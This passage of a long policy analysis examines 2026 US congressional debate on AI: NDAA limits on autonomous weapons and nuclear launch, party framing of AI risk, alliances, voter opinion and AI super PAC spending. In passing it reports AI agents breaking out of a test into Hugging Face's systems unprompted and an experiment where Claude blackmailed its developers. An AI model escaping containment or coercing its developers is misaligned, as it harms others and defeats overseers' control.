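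A court might also strike down the committees' veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot block an executive decision on its own, and a single committee has a weaker claim to that power than a whole chamber. If a court struck down only the veto, the secretary would only have to notify the committees and wait. The Pentagon rarely ignores the committees that write its budget, so an objection might work even without legal force.

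### What the committee added

The committee's draft gives the idea of human judgment more content than the Coons–Reed levels do. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and supply enough data for the operators to do it;
- include a way to intervene or to end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that return control to a person;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

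The records may be the most useful of these. An investigator who wants to know why a weapon hit a school currently depends on what people remember and what the military chose to save. With a log of the target data, the investigator could tell whether the cause was an old map or a misread image, and find who approved the map. Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility" depends on something like this, since it is hard to hold people responsible for a decision that nobody can reconstruct. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, said in an article republished by Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to a fear that the country could be "legally and ethically exposed" if such weapons killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker.

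The draft also creates a central repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which the Coons–Reed bill lacked. Near misses are worth recording because they are much more common than disasters and show the same faults. However, the repository's usefulness will depend on how well incidents are reported, and commanders have some reason not to report near misses.

The office of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to test the systems to make sure that they work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. An NDAA sets policy and authorizes spending, but separate appropriations bills provide the money, so Congress could require the tests without funding enough people to do them. Among other things, the Coons–Reed version would require the office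 to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", check that operators can turn systems off, and test a weapon again when an update puts it into a new operating state.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists the whole package in a single bullet point under cybersecurity, data and AI. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the draft's "important steps" (*Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*). Wilbanks and Chappell welcomed the Senate's efforts but warned of important gaps in protecting civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

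### Anthropic's two conditions

The committee's prohibitions address both uses that Anthropic refused to allow, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This would change the company's dispute with the Pentagon, because a contract for "any lawful use" does not cover a use that Congress prohibits. The limits would come from elected lawmakers and apply to all suppliers, which would answer Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about a private veto.

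The draft still would not give Anthropic everything it asked for. As described above, nobody has said how much judgment is enough under the ban on lethal force. The surveillance ban in the Coons–Reed bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, and from analyzing information about them where the Constitution does not permit it, "regardless of the origin of the data used". But the ban exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

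That exemption removes much of the ban's effect. Anthropic objected that existing law is out of date, and a rule that permits whatever existing law permits does not address that objection. The Arms Control Association also found the committee's language on surveillance less specific than the language in the other Democratic senators' bills.

The Coons–Reed bill has no penalty for a secretary who breaks any of these bans. Congress would have to rely on the annual reports the bill requires through January 2037 and on its power to withhold money.

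### "Maximize uses"

The section of the Coons–Reed bill that sets these limits would first make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The Arms Control Association reads the committee's version as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

The sponsors of the restraints wrote the "maximize" clause themselves. It probably helped them, because Republicans would have had more trouble accepting a bill that treated autonomous weapons as a mistake. The Republican majority accepted the sponsors' language into the base text, the draft that the committee starts from, so no member had to win a vote to add it. The committee worked on the bill in a week of closed sessions, according to MeriTalk, so the public cannot see how the bargaining went.

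The race frame is easier to find elsewhere in the bill. The preface to the committee's summary warns of "an axis of aggressors" that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and says competition with them will decide whether the century is "American-led" or belongs to authoritarian regimes. The bill authorizes more than $1 billion extra for unmanned vessels and allows the Pentagon to create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) puts section 1641, on using AI agents "at scale and speed", a few lines above section 1647, on the rules for autonomous weapons. Another section requires a yearly assessment of how much certain AI chips help China's military.

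A supporter would say the two aims are compatible, because testing and a working off switch make commanders more willing to use the weapons. This is Jack Clark's argument about seat belts, and it fits a military customer better than a civilian one, since armies are directly harmed when their own weapons are unreliable. The aims do conflict when time is short. If an official has to choose between finishing a test and sending a drone to a war, the phrase "to the extent practicable" gives some support to either choice.

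The section on agents is a clearer case of haste. The committee approved it in June, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The bill calls for security standards for the Pentagon's agents, but it most clearly guards against attacks on them by outsiders, and nobody had attacked the agents involved in the July incident.

### Keeping AI away from the launch decision

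The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is older than the other provisions. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill to forbid it. The bill, which did not pass, would have cut off federal money for any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for a nuclear launch, without "meaningful human control".

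Part of the idea entered the NDAA for fiscal 2025 as a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A statement of policy carries more weight than a "sense of Congress", but it does not prohibit anything. The 2026 draft would turn it into a flat ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Because it includes "detonation", which the ban proposed by Coons and Reed does not, the draft would also cover weapons already in flight or in place.

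This rule has the widest support of any in the draft and requires the least sacrifice. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons, and no lawmaker argues that, to keep up with China, the country needs machines that can start a nuclear war. A law would still be useful because a later administration could drop the promise on its own.

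But a human can make the launch decision and still be following a machine's recommendation. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, software ranks the possible responses and picks the targets, and a president with ten minutes to act approves the top option. This complies with the ban because the president made the decision, although every fact behind it came from a computer. This is why Gillibrand wanted to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The committee left that out, dropping a protection that the 2023 bill had included. Even Gillibrand's targeting ban would not cover warning systems. In 1983, Soviet computers reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. If he had trusted the computers, a rule requiring a human to make the launch decision would not have corrected the error.

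### The House version and the votes

The House started earlier, on May 26, when Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs its Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat, released drafts covering the subjects of all seven subcommittees. Unlike in some years, the subcommittees did not hold their own markups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The draft on cyber and technology, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included one section on deploying AI quickly and another on updating the policy on autonomous weapons. The Senate would put the existing review process into law, so the two chambers would have to agree on how much freedom the Pentagon keeps to change it.

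The full House committee approved the bill 44 to 12 on June 4, after debates about the war with Iran that Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged. The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 the following week, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

Support for the bill narrowed on the floor. On July 14 a Senate motion to begin work on it got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its version the following week, 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Senate leaders moved to take up their bill again on July 27, but Congress left for the midterm campaign with the defense budget unsettled.

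By November, the main obstacle to the bill was not autonomous weapons but the size of the defense budget, followed closely by the question of what Congress should do about renewed military action against Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The AI provisions benefit from being a small part of a $1.14 trillion defense bill that has to pass, because hardly anyone will vote against it over an incident repository, but they also have to wait while Congress settles unrelated disputes. In late October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails into the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

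### Where the bill stands in December

Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the NDAA had "really been riding" with the defense spending negotiations and that the two would "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a single package. It would keep the government open after its funding runs out on December 11 and might also include the NDAA and a farm bill (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Thune said the text would have to be released that weekend.

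Funding for the Iran war remained in dispute. Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and other Democrats want the package to cut off the money unless Congress authorizes the war. Thune argued that many Democrats who care about national security would see that the Pentagon has other needs. The agreement reached the same day to add three chip-export bills gives some members of both parties another reason to vote for the NDAA.

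Hegseth's new robotics command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is in doubt. Under a memo published on December 3, it would be running by next October, with a nominee to lead it ready by early January. The Pentagon wants Congress to give the command its own purchasing powers, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports signs of resistance from the Republican head of the House Armed Services Committee. The Senate's more aggressive AI provisions may therefore have as much trouble as its restraints.

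If the package fails and no other bill replaces it by early January, the Senate's text will lapse with this Congress. Reed would then normally be in line to chair the committee that approved his language, and he could put it into next year's bill. Until some version passes, the Pentagon will set the rules on autonomous weapons in its revised directive.

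## Do the arguments follow party lines?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagree much more about regulating AI than about the race with China, which both parties invoke. Fear of extinction is more common among Democrats, but a few Republicans share it. Nobody seems to have tested these impressions by counting how often members use the race and existential-risk frames in speeches, hearings and press releases, though several people have measured something similar.

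### Counting the members

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, labeled 256 members of Congress "critical", "positive" or "mixed" on AI, based on their public statements and bills. The 256 were a little under half of the total. She labeled nearly 70 percent of the Republicans positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats critical. In each party, less than 15 percent took the opposite view.

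Mathur emailed every member to ask whether her label for them was right. Anxious press aides to Democrats she had labeled "critical" said the word oversimplified their bosses' views. Representative Dave Min, one of those Democrats, had told a House roundtable that he feared a revolution over AI. After he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", Mathur moved him to "mixed". About a dozen Democrats left the critical group after their offices responded. If they had stayed, almost 70 percent of Democrats would have been critical, the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted to move from mixed to positive.

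The Democrats therefore look more divided than the Republicans partly because their offices asked for different labels. Min may well hold both views, and Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". But an office's objection to the word "critical" also shows that it thinks the label would hurt.

Her categories describe attitudes to AI and to regulation, not frames. Sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws counted toward "critical", and calling for faster permits counted toward "positive". A Democrat who wants to keep chips from China and one who fears extinction could both be classed as "critical". The replies she received are better evidence of frames, since several Republicans brought up China without being asked. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue".

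*What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to measuring the two frames. The post used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on China. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, and 100 meant that competition with China alone drove the member's position.

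Most members with a score mentioned China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China. The scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise, though most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. Whether members took AGI seriously showed no pattern by party.

The post names 21 members who take very powerful AI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. It describes nine of the Democrats as at least somewhat worried about safety, and four of the Republicans, including a "maybe" for Dan Crenshaw of Texas based on a podcast he recorded in 2023. The other six Republicans worry only or mainly about losing to China, as does one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin. Members of both parties in this small group expect very powerful AI, but they tend to fear different things about it.

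Two legislators rank the dangers in opposite ways. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too much to ignore. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the country falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, thought humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but he wanted to win since "the cat's out of the bag".

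The author warns that the scores are noisy and that AI wrote much of the code. Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, so the results describe only the members who talk about AI. The post compares each score with members' ideology but doesn't compare the scores with each other, so it doesn't show how many members use both frames. Someone could still make that comparison, because the author published the quotations. They would also need to update the scores, which predate the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warning.

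Academic work on hearings has not settled whether the arguments follow party lines. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the themes of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. It identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", which ties AI so closely to American business and democracy that criticizing AI becomes difficult, but it does not count how often each party used this theme.

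Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, built a much larger collection from 16,130 hearings held over about 20 years, up to early 2022. They trained software to guess a member's party from the wording of a question. It was right 59 percent of the time, 8 points better than always guessing the larger party. In some committees it did little better than chance, and in others it was right more than 70 percent of the time. Anyone counting AI frames would therefore need to compare committees as well as parties, since a Republican on a defense committee and one on a commerce committee may sound less alike than two members of different parties on the same committee.

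### What trade debates suggest

A study of trade policy gives some idea of what such a count might find. For *Who Drives the Security Narrative in US Trade Policy?*, Yavuz, Mateo and Dür (2026) collected 69,343 speeches, press releases and other statements by members of Congress and executive officials from 2001 to early 2025. They used a language model to identify texts in which at least one paragraph tied trade to national security, war or peace, or economic resilience. Republicans in Congress were about 5 percentage points more likely than Democrats to make this connection, and members of Congress were 22 points more likely than executive officials.

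The researchers had expected the executive to use security arguments more than Congress, because presidents gain power over trade when it becomes a security matter. They suggest that members of Congress whose districts want trade protection may use security arguments to win over colleagues whose voters have no stake in that protection. The result may also partly reflect the sources, which left out social media posts, including President Trump's.

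If AI resembles trade, the party gap in talk of an AI race would be small, and much smaller than the gap Mathur found over AI itself. The chip debate is consistent with this. Gregory Meeks and Brian Mast disagree about most things, but both can argue to colleagues that a chip sale helps the Chinese army. Trade is only a rough guide, though, because each party is divided over tariffs for reasons unrelated to AI.

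### How a new issue becomes a party issue

Congress was once less divided on AI. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that "a lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt" after Trump decided to take a hands-off approach at the start of his term.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, offer an explanation that does not depend on one president. They studied state legislatures rather than Congress, surveying 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and tracing how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed four AI laws between 2019 and 2022.

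The legislators in both parties generally supported regulating AI but disagreed about how to do it. Sixty-five percent wanted to start right away, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight.

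Jacobson and her colleagues identify four things that can turn such an issue partisan: how sponsors define the problem, what tool they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy area they attach the bill to. Idaho's law on software that assesses defendants before trial shows the effect of the first two. The original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias, and this started an argument about race. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and asked only for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously. An association of bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped write the bill.

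In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against requiring some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Colorado legislators split along party lines in 2021 over a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, after insurance associations testified against it and civil rights groups testified for it. But in 2022, a bill there to restrict facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had supported it, and few companies showed up to oppose it.

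By this reasoning, the parties should find it easier to share a concern about extinction than one about discrimination, because extinction is a new problem that neither party already owns. They would then disagree mostly about the remedy. Congress has followed this pattern fairly well. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal agreed on testing, while no Republican senator has joined Sanders in proposing a ban enforced by a new federal department.

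The study is a limited guide to Congress. Only about 2 percent of the legislators the researchers emailed took part. All four bills in the study became law, so the researchers could not observe a party dispute that killed a bill. The research also ended before ChatGPT came out. But the study shows that the parties were already dividing over some AI rules while Trump was out of office.

*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), Chamber of Progress' analysis of 28 congressional hearings from that year, found that Republicans were far more likely to talk about China and competitiveness, and Democrats about discrimination, misinformation and labor. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group with an interest in what Congress does, and its analysis covers an early stage of the debate. Trump's return to office probably widened an existing division.

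### Four alliances

Members of both parties still work together on particular questions, and the partners change with the question.

| Shared aim | Republicans | Democrats and Sanders | What divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control dangerous AI | Hawley, Luna, Moran | Sanders, Casar, Blumenthal, Lieu | Whether to ban it, test it or require an off switch |
| National rules for AI companies | Obernolte, Cruz | Trahan, Klobuchar | Whether to override state laws, and how strict to be |
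| Keep advanced chips from China | Banks, Mast, Moolenaar | Meeks, Warren, Schumer | Whether American companies also need stricter rules at home |
| Keep people in charge of weapons | Barrett | Beyer, Kelly, Coons, Reed | How much human judgment the law should demand |

The alliance on dangerous AI got the most attention, mainly because of the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event in Washington on September 15, 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organized it. Sanders spoke to nearly 300 people, and Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist who once advised Trump in the White House, followed him on stage. Before the event, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon would join them.

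Sanders and Bannon both accused the heads of the technology companies of having too much power, so in Robert Entman's framing theory they shared a cause. They agreed on little else. Sanders warned of AI that surpasses human intelligence and escapes control, while Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers." Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on a treaty. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Bannon wanted to stop exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Those measures would make a treaty hard to negotiate and even harder to check, since each side would need some access to the other's work.

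The coalition was also broader outside Congress than inside it. The groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders as well as the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. Common Dreams listed four sitting members from the Democratic side among the scheduled speakers, and one Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn's AI bill begins with a duty of care for chatbot makers, which is far short of a ban on superintelligence. Child safety advocates were also at the event, so she had reason to attend even if she did not believe AI could cause human extinction.

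Hawley also agrees with Sanders less than their shared anger suggests. At his September 30 hearing on rogue AI, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He complained instead about executives' "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He opposed letting the companies write their own rules or exempting them from antitrust law so they could work together on safety.

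Hawley is drafting a liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would cover companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Hawley can support the bill without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction, because he only has to believe that the companies are careless. This makes the alliance easier for other Republicans to join, but they could also leave it once the companies became more careful, while Sanders would still want his ban.

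The chip alliance has gone further than the others and relies most on the race frame. In June, Jim Banks and Mast said their chip bills had broad bipartisan support, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Mast blamed the delay on colleagues who did not understand AI, and called Congress an "old dog" that dislikes new tricks. Six months later, leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill.

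The alliance on weapons is more heavily Democratic. In the state survey, 65 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed their benefits. This gap was among the widest in the survey and too large for the small sample alone to explain, though the respondents may not be typical. In Congress, Democrats wrote most of the bills on human control, but Republican Tom Barrett joined one of them, and Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted some limits in June.

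Some members belong to more than one alliance. At the June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China, Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates its own research, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which the AI model Claude blackmailed its developers. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, telling witnesses that their testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". The committee exists to promote competition with China, so these members were at least hearing about both dangers together. Republicans may find it easier to raise loss of control there, where they are unlikely to seem soft on Beijing.

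### Arguments inside each party

Hawley's plan put him at odds with Republicans on his own panel. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Rick Scott of Florida said much the same. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion article in RedState, compared the liability plan to charging a carmaker when robbers use one of its cars as a getaway car. The comparison fits an AI that follows a criminal's orders, but it fits the Hugging Face agents poorly because nobody had ordered them to attack. A carmaker would be liable if its cars committed robberies on their own.

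Other Republicans have opposed Trump over state AI laws and chip sales. The three disputes involve different people, so there is no single faction of Republican skeptics. Trump can lose on chips, where China hawks can cite his own promise to beat China, and still keep most of his party opposed to mandatory safety rules.

Democrats disagree mainly about whether to stop work on the most advanced systems or write rules for it. Elizabeth Warren moved closer to Sanders's position when she backed a pause on September 16, the day after the Assembly (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Sanders has deepened the disagreement by also proposing that the public own half of the country's AI companies and that every American receive a $1,000 dividend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. A Republican who agreed with everything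 he said about superintelligence might still not want to be associated with those proposals.

Representative Lieu both attacks Republicans on AI and works with them. According to his office, he said he could not name one law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed this term, then praised Republican Jay Obernolte for his draft with Trahan. His complaint was slightly overstated, since the House had passed the Take It Down Act, which covers fake intimate images made with AI, by 409 votes to 2.

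### Did September 2026 change the pattern?

More Republican lawmakers voiced concern about AI after Trump called the idea of it destroying humanity a hoax. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Republicans rarely contradict Trump, but Congress has about 270 Republicans, and those who take the risks seriously may fear hackers or chatbots for children, not necessarily extinction. Anna Paulina Luna went further than most by calling for a special session.

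Democrats became more willing to use strong language. Casar admitted at the Assembly that he had "held back, for fear of sounding alarmist", and said the time for that had passed. If other members had been holding back, counts from before September understate how many were afraid. The calls Mathur received from press aides in June suggest that some members were at least careful about how they sounded.

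Cooperation on bills changed less. Solender pointed out that big bipartisan laws now usually follow crises, as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. In mid-September he listed several bipartisan pairs working on AI, but Hawley and Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran, and Trahan and Obernolte had introduced their bills before Coxon resigned. In the new effort, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses that also planned to work on a federal framework.

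The warnings may have pushed the parties further apart on remedies. Warren moved toward a pause while Republican leaders rejected emergency action, and talks between Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz stalled. Nobody has repeated Mathur's count since June, so the size of any shift is unknown.

Party positions on AI may change again when power changes hands. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used AI to classify what members of 33 national parliaments said about AI and work between 2023 and 2026. Parties in government were more likely to call AI an opportunity and support its adoption, and parties in opposition were more likely to call it a threat and want regulation, even after accounting for ideology. Some of the Democrats' current criticism may therefore come from being out of power. From January they will control both chambers, but a Republican will still be president, so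 they can keep blaming the administration for any harm AI does.

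## What do lawmakers gain from each argument?

How a lawmaker describes AI can bring them votes, campaign money, favor with party leaders or more power for a committee. Many members hold positions that match these interests, but that doesn't show that the interests came first. Timing is often the best clue. A member who took a position years before it brought any of these benefits probably believes it, while one who dropped a position just as it became unpopular was probably responding to voters.

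### What worries voters

Polls found that worry about AI was much more common than a strong attachment to leading in it. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 80 percent of respondents said they were concerned about AI, and 70 percent thought it would probably reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year. Roll Call also cites a RAND survey from the spring of 2025, in which 37 percent called American leadership in AI "critical", though others may have thought it important without choosing that word.

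Around the time of the Quinnipiac poll, NBC News found that 33 percent of registered voters thought neither party would handle AI well. Twenty percent favored the Republicans and 19 percent the Democrats, so either party could still hope to gain an advantage on the issue.

Public opinion has hardened since. CityNews reported that 64 percent of respondents in a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast", and that Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

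The wish for human control is the finding closest to the existential-risk frame, but people can want control for many reasons. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Sanders's warnings about runaway machines may appeal to such voters even if they have never thought about extinction.

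The race frame seems to win fewer votes. Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that it might make data centers "more palatable" to Republicans. But he said voters had already been asked to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war with Iran, and most of them weren't persuaded. After the midterms, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quoted the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes, who said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Joynes works for technology clients, who might prefer to blame the losses on the slogan rather than on the industry.

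If the slogan wins so few votes, members must have other reasons to use it. It may persuade colleagues more than voters, as security arguments seem to do in trade debates, and it may also persuade a president who talks the same way.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters who dislike AI can vote on data centers, though not on AI models. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejecting 13 that would have helped it (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

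An August survey of 1,000 adults found a wider gap between the parties. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or its makers, and 10 percent utility bills.

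Among opponents of data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to Democratic support after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That makes it less likely that opponents were simply Democrats already, but some people may have turned against data centers because a candidate they liked was attacking the facilities.

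Data centers seem to have mattered to many voters without being their main issue. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI was the "bottom option", with 1 percent saying it drove their vote. Both results could be right, because a voter can call data centers a major factor and still name grocery prices as the main one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centers mattered to more than half of voters but were not the top issue. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby and voted Republican anyway.

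Another CBS News analysis called the election a referendum on President Trump, citing the cost of living, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the decision to attack Iran. Data centers may have added to the Democrats' victory, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused it.

Politicians act on what they think voters want, and some changed position quickly. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as the backlash grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said he had paused permits "in name only". Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, also changed his view and lost his race for the Senate. The timing of these changes is good evidence that voters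 influenced both men. Their defeats don't show that changing position hurt them, since Republicans who kept their positions lost too.

Anger at data centers also gives members who fear extinction a way to reach voters who don't. Sanders's March moratorium bill warned about extinction in its findings and addressed electricity bills in its clauses. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, combined the extinction warning with resentment of tech executives in his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." Voters can share that resentment without believing the warning.

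### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the midterms. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules instead of state ones | Stricter rules for AI developers |
| Main donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife ($25 million); the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($100 million) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
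| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws such as New York's and California's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Both companies say they are independent of the groups. Anthropic told Public First's nonprofit arm not to spend Anthropic's money on elections, but a group with $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. Election filings show that the nonprofit gave its three super PACs about $24 million.

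Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races, and Public First's won 59 percent. Those win rates are weak evidence of the money's influence, because Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win. Sledge calculated from election filings that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and its network had recently reported $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

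The networks spent far more on primaries, $50.7 million. About two-fifths of that went to the Manhattan House primary that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost in June. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, though more of the AI money was on his side.

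The fight also hurt the winning network. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. In the last weeks of the campaign, a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

Neither network did much to promote its views about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The networks' strategists presumably did not think that talking about beating China or preventing extinction would win these races.

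Some of the money followed positions that members already held. When Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, it praised "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. It also spent more than $982,000 on ads supporting Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, making him one of its largest early beneficiaries, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. At the House China committee's June 2025 hearing, two months before Leading the Future launched, Torres had described superintelligence as a race with a winner.

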